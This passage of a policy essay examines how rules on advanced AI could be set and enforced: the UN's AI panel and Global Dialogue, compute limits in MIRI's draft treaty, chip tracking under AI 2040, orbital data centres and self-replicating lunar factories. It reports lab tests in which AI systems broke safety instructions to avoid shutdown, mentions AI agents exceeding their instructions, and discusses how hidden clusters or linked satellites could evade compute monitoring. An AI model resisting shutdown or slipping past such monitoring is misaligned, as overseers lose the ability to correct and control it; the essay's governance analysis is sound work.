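Lunar diplomacy is at a much earlier stage. The Space Review's *ATLAC and the early emergence of lunar governance* describes the UN space committee's new Action Team on Lunar Activities Consultation, which chose co-chairs from Romania and Pakistan in February 2025 to balance the American-led Artemis programme against the rival Chinese and Russian plan for a lunar base. The team will consider whether to set up an international mechanism for consulting on lunar activities. A separate working group is considering rules on space resources, and both have until 2027.

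Ten states sent the team suggestions, asking for advance notice of missions, shared data, protection for sites of special interest, and standards for safety and the environment. Self-replicating machines are not on The Space Review's list of the suggested topics, but a duty to announce missions could easily include disclosing whether a machine can copy itself.

Nobody in these talks seems to want a lunar equivalent of the International Seabed Authority. Most states rejected the Moon Agreement, and a major reason was fear of a body whose approval they would need in advance. Even the Space Treaty Project, which campaigns for a new agreement, proposes an agency that would keep records and help states consult, but would leave every substantive decision to the states. Such an agency could receive notice of a self-replicating factory but could not refuse it permission.

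### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The UN's AI bodies have even less authority than its lunar team. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue. The panel must produce a yearly report that is relevant to policy but makes no policy recommendations. Neither body may deal with military AI, although Guterres said when he opened the Dialogue that AI "does not respect that line" between military and non-military uses, according to the United Nations.

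States created the panel by consensus but disagreed over its members. The General Assembly appointed 40 experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations. The American delegate said that her government would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, the Inquirer reports. The panel has no authority over AI, so the strength of this objection suggests that the United States would also oppose an assembly that had some.

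The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than four months after its first meeting. Its main points were these:

- AI systems are improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. One study found that the length of certain software tasks they can complete doubles every four to seven months.
- There is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and evidence is growing that some already break them. In laboratory tests, systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down.
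- Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.
- More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, but they rarely measure whether they work.
- Governments face an "evidence dilemma", since by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act.

The last point seems hard to reconcile with the panel's own mandate. The panel may only review existing research, so it depends on what companies and outside scientists have published, and it has no right to test a model or enter a laboratory. Within those limits it has been useful, because countries with no AI industry now have an account of the risks that was not written by an AI company or a great power. The panel also plans shorter briefs and lists AI in space as a possible subject.

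Its independence will depend partly on how it is funded. The General Assembly told the UN to support it from existing resources and invited donations, which the UN must make public. The first donors were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. The invitation extends to the private sector, so companies that build AI are also allowed to donate.

### What the first Global Dialogue decided

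The Dialogue of July 2026 made no binding decision, created no institution and adopted no red line. It had little power to do so, because its founding resolution describes a platform for discussion and lets its co-chairs only choose topics and write a summary. The next meeting had also been scheduled in advance.

Several proposals from the meeting could be mistaken for results. Guterres called for a child safety pledge under which companies would test AI systems for risks to children before release, but this was his own appeal (Johnson, *From AI to ‘killer robots’*). He also announced that more than 20 countries supported a network to help poorer states build their AI skills. Civil society groups asked the co-chairs to include in their summary red lines against, among other things, social scoring and AI that worsens biological or nuclear threats (CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural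 United Nations Global Dialogue*).

The consultations before the meeting may help explain why it adopted no red lines. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that they drew over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The paper also reports that the United States took part only at working level. At a discussion it summarises, some participants saw the meeting as the first real chance for poorer countries to influence AI governance, and others found it abstract.

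China is meanwhile building an alternative. At a conference in Shanghai later in July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization. Participants in the same discussion noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined, and described it as more about appearances than commitments. Because the United States is wary of UN bodies and China is founding its own organization, a universal AI agency seems unlikely soon.

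For the next Dialogue, in May 2027, the co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold talks between governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. States will have to agree on a text for the first time in this process, which gives the campaigners behind the Citizens' Track something definite to influence. The text will feed into a wider UN review of digital policy, where the General Assembly may also decide whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue.

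## Detecting and stopping violations on Earth, in orbit and on the Moon

Whoever writes the rules for advanced AI, someone has to enforce them by defining a breach, detecting it, attributing it to a state or company, and responding. Each step depends on the ones before it. For example, a speed camera can detect a speeding car, but police can't fine the driver if mud on the number plate keeps them from identifying the car.

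| Step | Earth | Orbit | Moon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define | Training above a compute limit | The same limit, if states extend it to satellites | No agreed rule on self-replication |
| Detect | Chip records, inspectors, informants | Anyone can track a satellite, but not what it computes | Visits, and photographs from lunar orbit |
| Attribute | The owner of the site and the user of the chips | The state of registry, though the user may be elsewhere | Clear for machines sent from Earth, doubtful for machines made there |
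| Respond | Sanctions, remote shutdown, force as a last resort | Withdraw licences or signals | Stop supplies from Earth |

### Tracking chips on Earth

Most plans for detecting and stopping violations on Earth start with chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes compute as one of the most promising places to check on developers, partly because advanced systems need it. Governments could control where chips go, change how they work, or both.

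The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, has published a detailed draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run and the number of chips that anyone may keep together without supervision. The draft counts chips in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, which performs about 10^15 operations a second.

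| Limit in the MIRI draft | What happens above it |
|---|---|
| 10^22 operations in a training run | The developer must report the run beforehand, and US and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve it |
| 10^23 operations of further training on a model older than the treaty | Prohibited |
| 10^24 operations in a new training run | Prohibited |
| Computing capacity of 16 H100s in one place or on one fast network | The chips must be in a declared site that inspectors monitor |

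Few hobbyists would exceed the chip limit by accident, because sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed in a low-precision format, these chips would need about a week to reach the lower training limit of 10^22 operations and about two years to reach the upper limit of 10^24. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore avoid supervision but would struggle to train a prohibited model.

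If a larger cluster had 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and spending 40% of that capacity on useful work, it would perform 4 × 10^18 useful operations a second and reach 10^24 in 2.9 days. The draft gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, by which time the model would be finished.

Enforcing the treaty would therefore depend on finding the chips before anyone misused them. Members would have 120 days to move all larger clusters into declared sites. They would then update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect difficulty finding those with fewer than 100. New chips are easier to track because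 one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors and depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. The draft also offers asylum to people who report violations.

A member that suspected a hidden site could ask for a challenge inspection. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the governing council's call, up to 20 times a year. But the council acts by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China. The draft makes no exception when one of them is the suspect, so each could block an inspection of itself. The draft also lets both run their own intelligence operations alongside the official inspections. These would help them discover cheating but would not get anyone into a site the host refused to open, and other members would have to trust what the two countries told them.

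The definition of a breach would also go out of date. According to Scher and colleagues, better methods have cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, 16 chips could do what takes 432 today. The draft would therefore ban research into more efficient training, and inspectors would interview researchers to check compliance. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, so this is more feasible than it sounds. The ban would still severely restrict science, and they say they dislike having to propose it.

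### The chips that AI 2040 would leave hidden

AI 2040 also centres on the United States and China but would let AI development continue under supervision. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips and trace an estimated 98.5% of existing ones through sales records and the visible size of large data centres. They would move these chips to licensed "whitesites", where each country's auditors could inspect the other's work. They would then raise a shared limit on AI ability together, pausing in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of the most gifted humans.

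Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the plan, give a similar figure of about 99% for the share of AI compute in large data centres that governments could declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. *Introducing Plan A* says the technology would take one or two years to prepare.

Finding 98.5% of a country's chips would be enough for AI 2040's plan but far from enough for MIRI's draft. If a country owned chips equal to 10 million H100s and hid 1.5% of them, those 150,000 chips, at 40% use, would pass MIRI's 10^24 limit in under five hours. AI 2040's plan only needs to keep a secret project from overtaking the open ones, which its forecasters think would take more than a decade. MIRI's draft is meant to prevent any training above that limit, so it would require finding nearly every large cluster.

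*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* responds to critics who have likened AI 2040's chip rules to a surveillance state. It says that factories, large buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections, much as makers and sellers of addictive medicines already do. Phones and laptops would be exempt at first, because training one leading model would take an estimated 5–10% of all such devices in the world. If production of consumer devices doubled, governments might have to limit it or require chips that cannot train AI. The post also notes that in January 2026 the US government began requiring chipmakers to check their customers' identities and security, as part of a policy on selling some chips to China.

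This reply is mostly convincing about surveillance, but the plan has other drawbacks. It would stop companies from training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Companies would instead publish their research methods so that others with enough chips could build comparable systems.

Publishing training methods could weaken the chip controls. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one reader argued that somebody would probably discover and publish a way to train dangerous AI on modest hardware, and wanted to restrict the sharing of such methods. A defender of the plan replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, and that the plan does try to slow progress in methods. Another participant noted that if only the two governments knew an extremely efficient method, each could use it secretly. Chip tracking works only while dangerous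 AI needs many chips, whether or not methods are published.

Defining a breach of the shared ceiling is also a problem. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no real procedures for making decisions. If American experts judged a new training method safe and Chinese experts did not, perfect monitoring would show both sides that somebody was using it, but not whether that was a breach.

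### A licence for a million satellites

SpaceX calls its planned network of orbital data centres Starmind. In November 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licensed a million satellites for the network, compared with about 17,000 satellites now in orbit. According to TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation*, the licence covers only the radio frequencies for backup links, tracking and emergency commands, and SpaceX must coordinate with federal agencies before using some of them.

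SpaceX must have one satellite working by 25 November 2033, 10% of the network by 2035, half by 2038 and all of it by 25 November 2040. Missing the first deadline would forfeit its 15-year licence, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, and missing a later one could also invalidate it. If SpaceX launched only as fast as the schedule required, it would have to add the last 500,000 satellites in about two years, or nearly 700 a day. The full network may well never exist, but even a tiny part of it would matter for AI rules.

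Amazon's satellite business, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society all asked the FCC to refuse SpaceX's application. The objections included the risk of collisions, satellites that fail to come down safely, and danger to people on the ground, the Los Angeles Times reports. The FCC received more than 1,500 public comments, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Receives Government Approval to Launch Space Data Centers* (2026). It rejected the petitions but attached conditions to its approval. SpaceX will check that satellites work at a low altitude before raising them, and must submit more documents on debris before using some of the orbits above 600 km. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's space company, is waiting for an answer to a similar application.

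None of the reported conditions concerns what the satellites compute, which is unsurprising because the agency's main job in space is to manage radio frequencies. Some other authority would have to oversee the computing.

### Whether satellites could train a prohibited model

Each Starmind satellite would have up to 250 kilowatts of electrical power. If a chip and its supporting equipment use 1.25 kilowatts, roughly what H100 servers need per chip today, one satellite could run 200 chips. Fifty satellites, or 0.005% of the licensed network, could then run the 10,000 chips in the earlier example.

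A single satellite could break MIRI's limit given enough time. At 40% use, its 200 chips would reach 10^24 operations in about 145 days. Training faster would require several satellites to work on one model and keep exchanging updates to it, which SpaceX's planned laser links would make possible.

How well this works depends on the speed of those links. A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes six operations per parameter (a number that training adjusts) for each token (a word or piece of a word). Training a model with 90 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 90 billion × 1.8 trillion operations, or just under 10^24.

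If the satellites process four million tokens in each step, training takes 450,000 steps. Fifty satellites could do the arithmetic for one step in about half a second. But a full set of changes to the model, at two bytes per parameter, is 180 gigabytes and would take more than 14 seconds to cross a laser link carrying 100 gigabits a second. If the satellites exchanged changes after every step, training would take about 78 days instead of three.

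Exchanging them every 30 steps would cut the total to just over five days if the model still learned as well, which is uncertain for large models. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful training run spread over separate sites has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of leading models. But MIRI's limit is also far below the scale of leading models, so linked satellites could plausibly break it even if they could not train the most advanced systems.

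### Why monitors would have to go up with the satellite

Any of these satellites would be hard to accommodate under MIRI's draft. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they exchange more than 25 gigabits a second, but each satellite would exceed the 16-chip limit on its own. The draft's example of an accessible site is one that inspectors can reach within 12 hours from an international airport. States would have to ban the satellites or write a separate rule for them.

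Other countries can track a satellite by radar, but that doesn't show them what it is computing. High power use can reveal a secret data centre on Earth, but a Starmind satellite openly produces a lot of solar power and gives off a lot of heat whether it is training a prohibited model or answering customers' questions. A rival would also find it hard to intercept a narrow laser beam between two satellites.

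Inspectors on Earth can return to attach a sensor to a network cable, but nobody could do that for thousands of satellites, so the sensors would have to be on board at launch. They could record traffic between the chips, compare samples of the computing work with what the operator had declared, and send reports signed with a key that the operator did not hold. Inspectors would need to watch engineers install the sensors and then seal the equipment until launch. The sensors would also have to run separately from the main computers, because the operator will keep updating the software on those computers.

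SpaceX could start deploying its satellites in 2028, possibly before adequate chip safeguards are ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop safeguards inside chips that could withstand a government secretly trying to cheat. If states agreed on a monitoring rule in 2030, they could apply it to new satellites, but those already in orbit would have to stop AI work, operate under weaker checks or be deorbited.

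A violation on a satellite would be easy to trace to a state, because the state of registry has jurisdiction over it and a duty to supervise its operator. Finding the person who broke the rule could be much harder, since the user might be a foreign customer, a hacker or an AI agent that had exceeded its instructions. MIRI's draft deals with part of this problem by making each state responsible for its own share of a violation. If a company in one country hired a person in another to run prohibited work on a third country's chips, all three governments would have to stop it.

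Chips that need permission to keep running would make it easier to respond to a violation. AI 2040 includes such chips for data centres on Earth, where each side's chips would stop unless they received encrypted "continue" messages from the other. In orbit, stopping chips this way would be far better than firing a missile, which could scatter fragments among other countries' satellites. China destroyed one of its own old satellites in a 2007 weapons test and left more than 3,000 pieces large enough to track. But this control would have to be built into the chips before launch, and the owner would have to be unable to remove it.

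### Consultation, visits and fault on the Moon

If the United States suspected that a Chinese factory on the Moon was copying itself, it would struggle to identify a treaty violation, because no treaty forbids replication. The duties of due regard and consultation in Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty would let the United States ask for talks, but only if it had reason to expect harmful interference. A factory copying itself 500 km from the nearest American equipment might not interfere with anyone for years. Even if China agreed to talk, it could continue building afterwards.

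Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty is more useful for detection. It opens all stations, installations, equipment and space vehicles on the Moon to representatives of other parties, who must give reasonable notice so that both sides can plan a safe visit. The treaty sets no deadline for admitting them. Access is "on a basis of reciprocity", which arguably leaves out countries with no station of their own. Visitors would need their own way to reach the site, and the article does not apply to satellites in orbit.

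Orbiting cameras could do much of the monitoring on the Moon without site visits. NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has photographed much of the surface at about half a metre per pixel. At that resolution, the 120-metre factory that NASA's team designed in 1980 would be 240 pixels wide, and a second one beside it would be obvious. A factory in a lava tube could stay hidden, although its solar panels and mining tracks might still be visible.

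If the factory damaged somebody else's equipment, the 1972 Liability Convention would apply. A launching state has to pay for damage its space object causes on the Earth's surface or to aircraft in flight, even if no one was careless. For damage to another country's space object elsewhere, it pays only if the damage was its fault or the fault of people for whom it is responsible.

That rule works better when a human driver ignores a warning than when a machine chooses its own route. Suppose an AI-controlled excavator crushes another country's rover. Engineers had tested the excavator thoroughly, nobody ordered the manoeuvre, and nobody can fully explain it. The rover's owner would have to prove human fault, probably using records that the excavator's operator holds. States could solve much of this problem by agreeing that whoever deploys an autonomous machine pays for the damage it does,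 regardless of fault, as they have already agreed for damage on Earth. A more modest change would treat missing records or inadequate tests as fault.

Even strict liability would not cover replication itself, because the convention deals with injury and damage to property. The convention also applies to space objects, and the owners of a second-generation machine made entirely from lunar metal could argue that it has no launching state because it was never launched. The better argument is probably that whoever launched the first machine should be liable for its copies, but states would be wise to put that in writing before a case arises.

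### Machines that follow the law

Another approach is to build machines that refuse to break the rules. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should design AI agents to obey the law even when their users order them to break it. The proposal covers AI agents in general, but it is especially appealing for the Moon because there are no police there to enforce the law.

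Programming rules into machines would work best for numerical limits. For example, NASA's guidelines for protecting historic sites advise keeping rovers at least 75 metres from the Apollo 11 lander, and since 2020 US law has required NASA to include its guidelines in agreements for lunar missions. An engineer can program that distance into a rover. Similarly, a factory's controller could block the building of another copy of the factory without a valid digital approval, and record every attempt. The Outer Space Treaty's requirement of "due regard" for other states' interests is much harder to program, because people disagree about what it requires.

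Someone also has to decide which law a machine is built to follow. The state of registry could instruct its machines to ignore a safety zone that another country considered binding, and an owner might replace the software after launch. Other states would therefore still need to check the program, perhaps by comparing its digital fingerprint with an approved version during a visit. Building legal compliance into machines could prevent many accidents and honest mistakes, but it is weak protection against a government that wants to cheat.

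### Launch licences as a control point

The best opportunity to control a lunar machine is before it leaves Earth. Inspectors can still examine it easily, its owner needs a launch licence, and few countries can land it on the Moon. By 2025, spacecraft from only five countries had made soft landings there. A launch licence could require the owner to disclose whether the machine can copy itself, list its chips, and install monitors and a way to stop it remotely. States already have a duty to authorise private missions, so they could set these conditions under national law without waiting for a new treaty.

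Licensing authorities can overlook cargo, as happened with the tardigrades on the Beresheet lander. A company that dislikes one country's conditions can seek a launch elsewhere, so the main launching states would need similar rules. Governments also compete for space business, and the American licence for Starmind suggests that a determined company can win approval despite strong objections.

Governments can also use launch licences to limit the chips that lunar factories import, but only until the factories make their own. SpaceX's planned electromagnetic launcher would weaken licensing earlier for satellites, because those built on the Moon would never pass through a launch site on Earth, though their imported chips still would.

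Chip-making equipment needs much stricter control than chips. Under MIRI's draft, members could normally sell each other chips, which wear out or become obsolete within a few years, but they would need the council's unanimous approval to sell the machines that make them. The same rule on the Moon would let companies send processors fairly freely, while the first cargo of chip-making machinery would need international agreement. Before that cargo left, states would have to settle how to monitor the lunar plant, because a launch licence would give them little control afterwards.

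### States outside and the use of force

An agreement does not bind states that refuse to join, so MIRI's draft begins with incentives for membership. Only members could buy AI chips and chip-making machines from other members. Countries outside the agreement would face sanctions if they tried to build superintelligence. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice, then surrender or disable its large clusters before leaving.

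If those measures failed, the draft would permit "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. A state could use them only as a last resort, would have to explain them publicly, and could not use them to take territory. Other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues argue that an explicit threat deters better than a vague one.

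However, the country under attack might not have joined the treaty or agreed to any of its terms. The draft cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and many governments would deny that training an AI model is one. The evidence would also not always be clear, because a data centre doing permitted work can look much like one doing prohibited work. A mistaken strike on a nuclear-armed country could cause the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent.

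AI 2040 relies on its two main members, the United States and China, threatening each other's data centres. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. If either country broke the deal, the other would destroy the cheater's data centres and stop sending the "continue" messages. Forethought doubts that cheating would be detected fast enough, because a country might need only days to gain a decisive lead and could copy its best models elsewhere before its data centres were destroyed.

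*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts even more that leaders would carry out the threat. If China destroyed American data centres, it would expect to lose its own in return, and with them much of its economy. The plan needs a country to attack despite the fear of retaliation that makes nuclear deterrence work. The paper adds that either government could use the same power for other reasons. For example, a country whose economy depended less on AI might gain from shutting down everyone's chips.

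A collapse of the deal would also become more dangerous over time, because AI 2040 would let the world's compute grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Its forecasters estimate that ten times more compute makes a runaway acceleration in AI research about five times faster. On that estimate, a collapse in 2033 would lead to an acceleration about 25 times faster than without the build-up, and a collapse in 2040 to one about 600 times faster. Forethought therefore leans towards limiting chips first and letting software improve slowly, though it is unsure which course is safer.

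As one fix, Forethought considers letting highly reliable AI systems order the strikes without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but it would also make a mistake far more dangerous. If the system had a 0.1% chance each month of mistaking permitted work for a breach, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years would be about 11%.

A reversible first response would be safer. Withholding "continue" messages for a day would cost a great deal of money, but if inspectors found nothing, the chips could start again the next morning. A satellite could also resume computing after a pause, and a lunar factory could resume work after a delayed delivery. These measures would not work against a country that makes its own chips and launches its own rockets, as China does, unless it had agreed to the locks beforehand.
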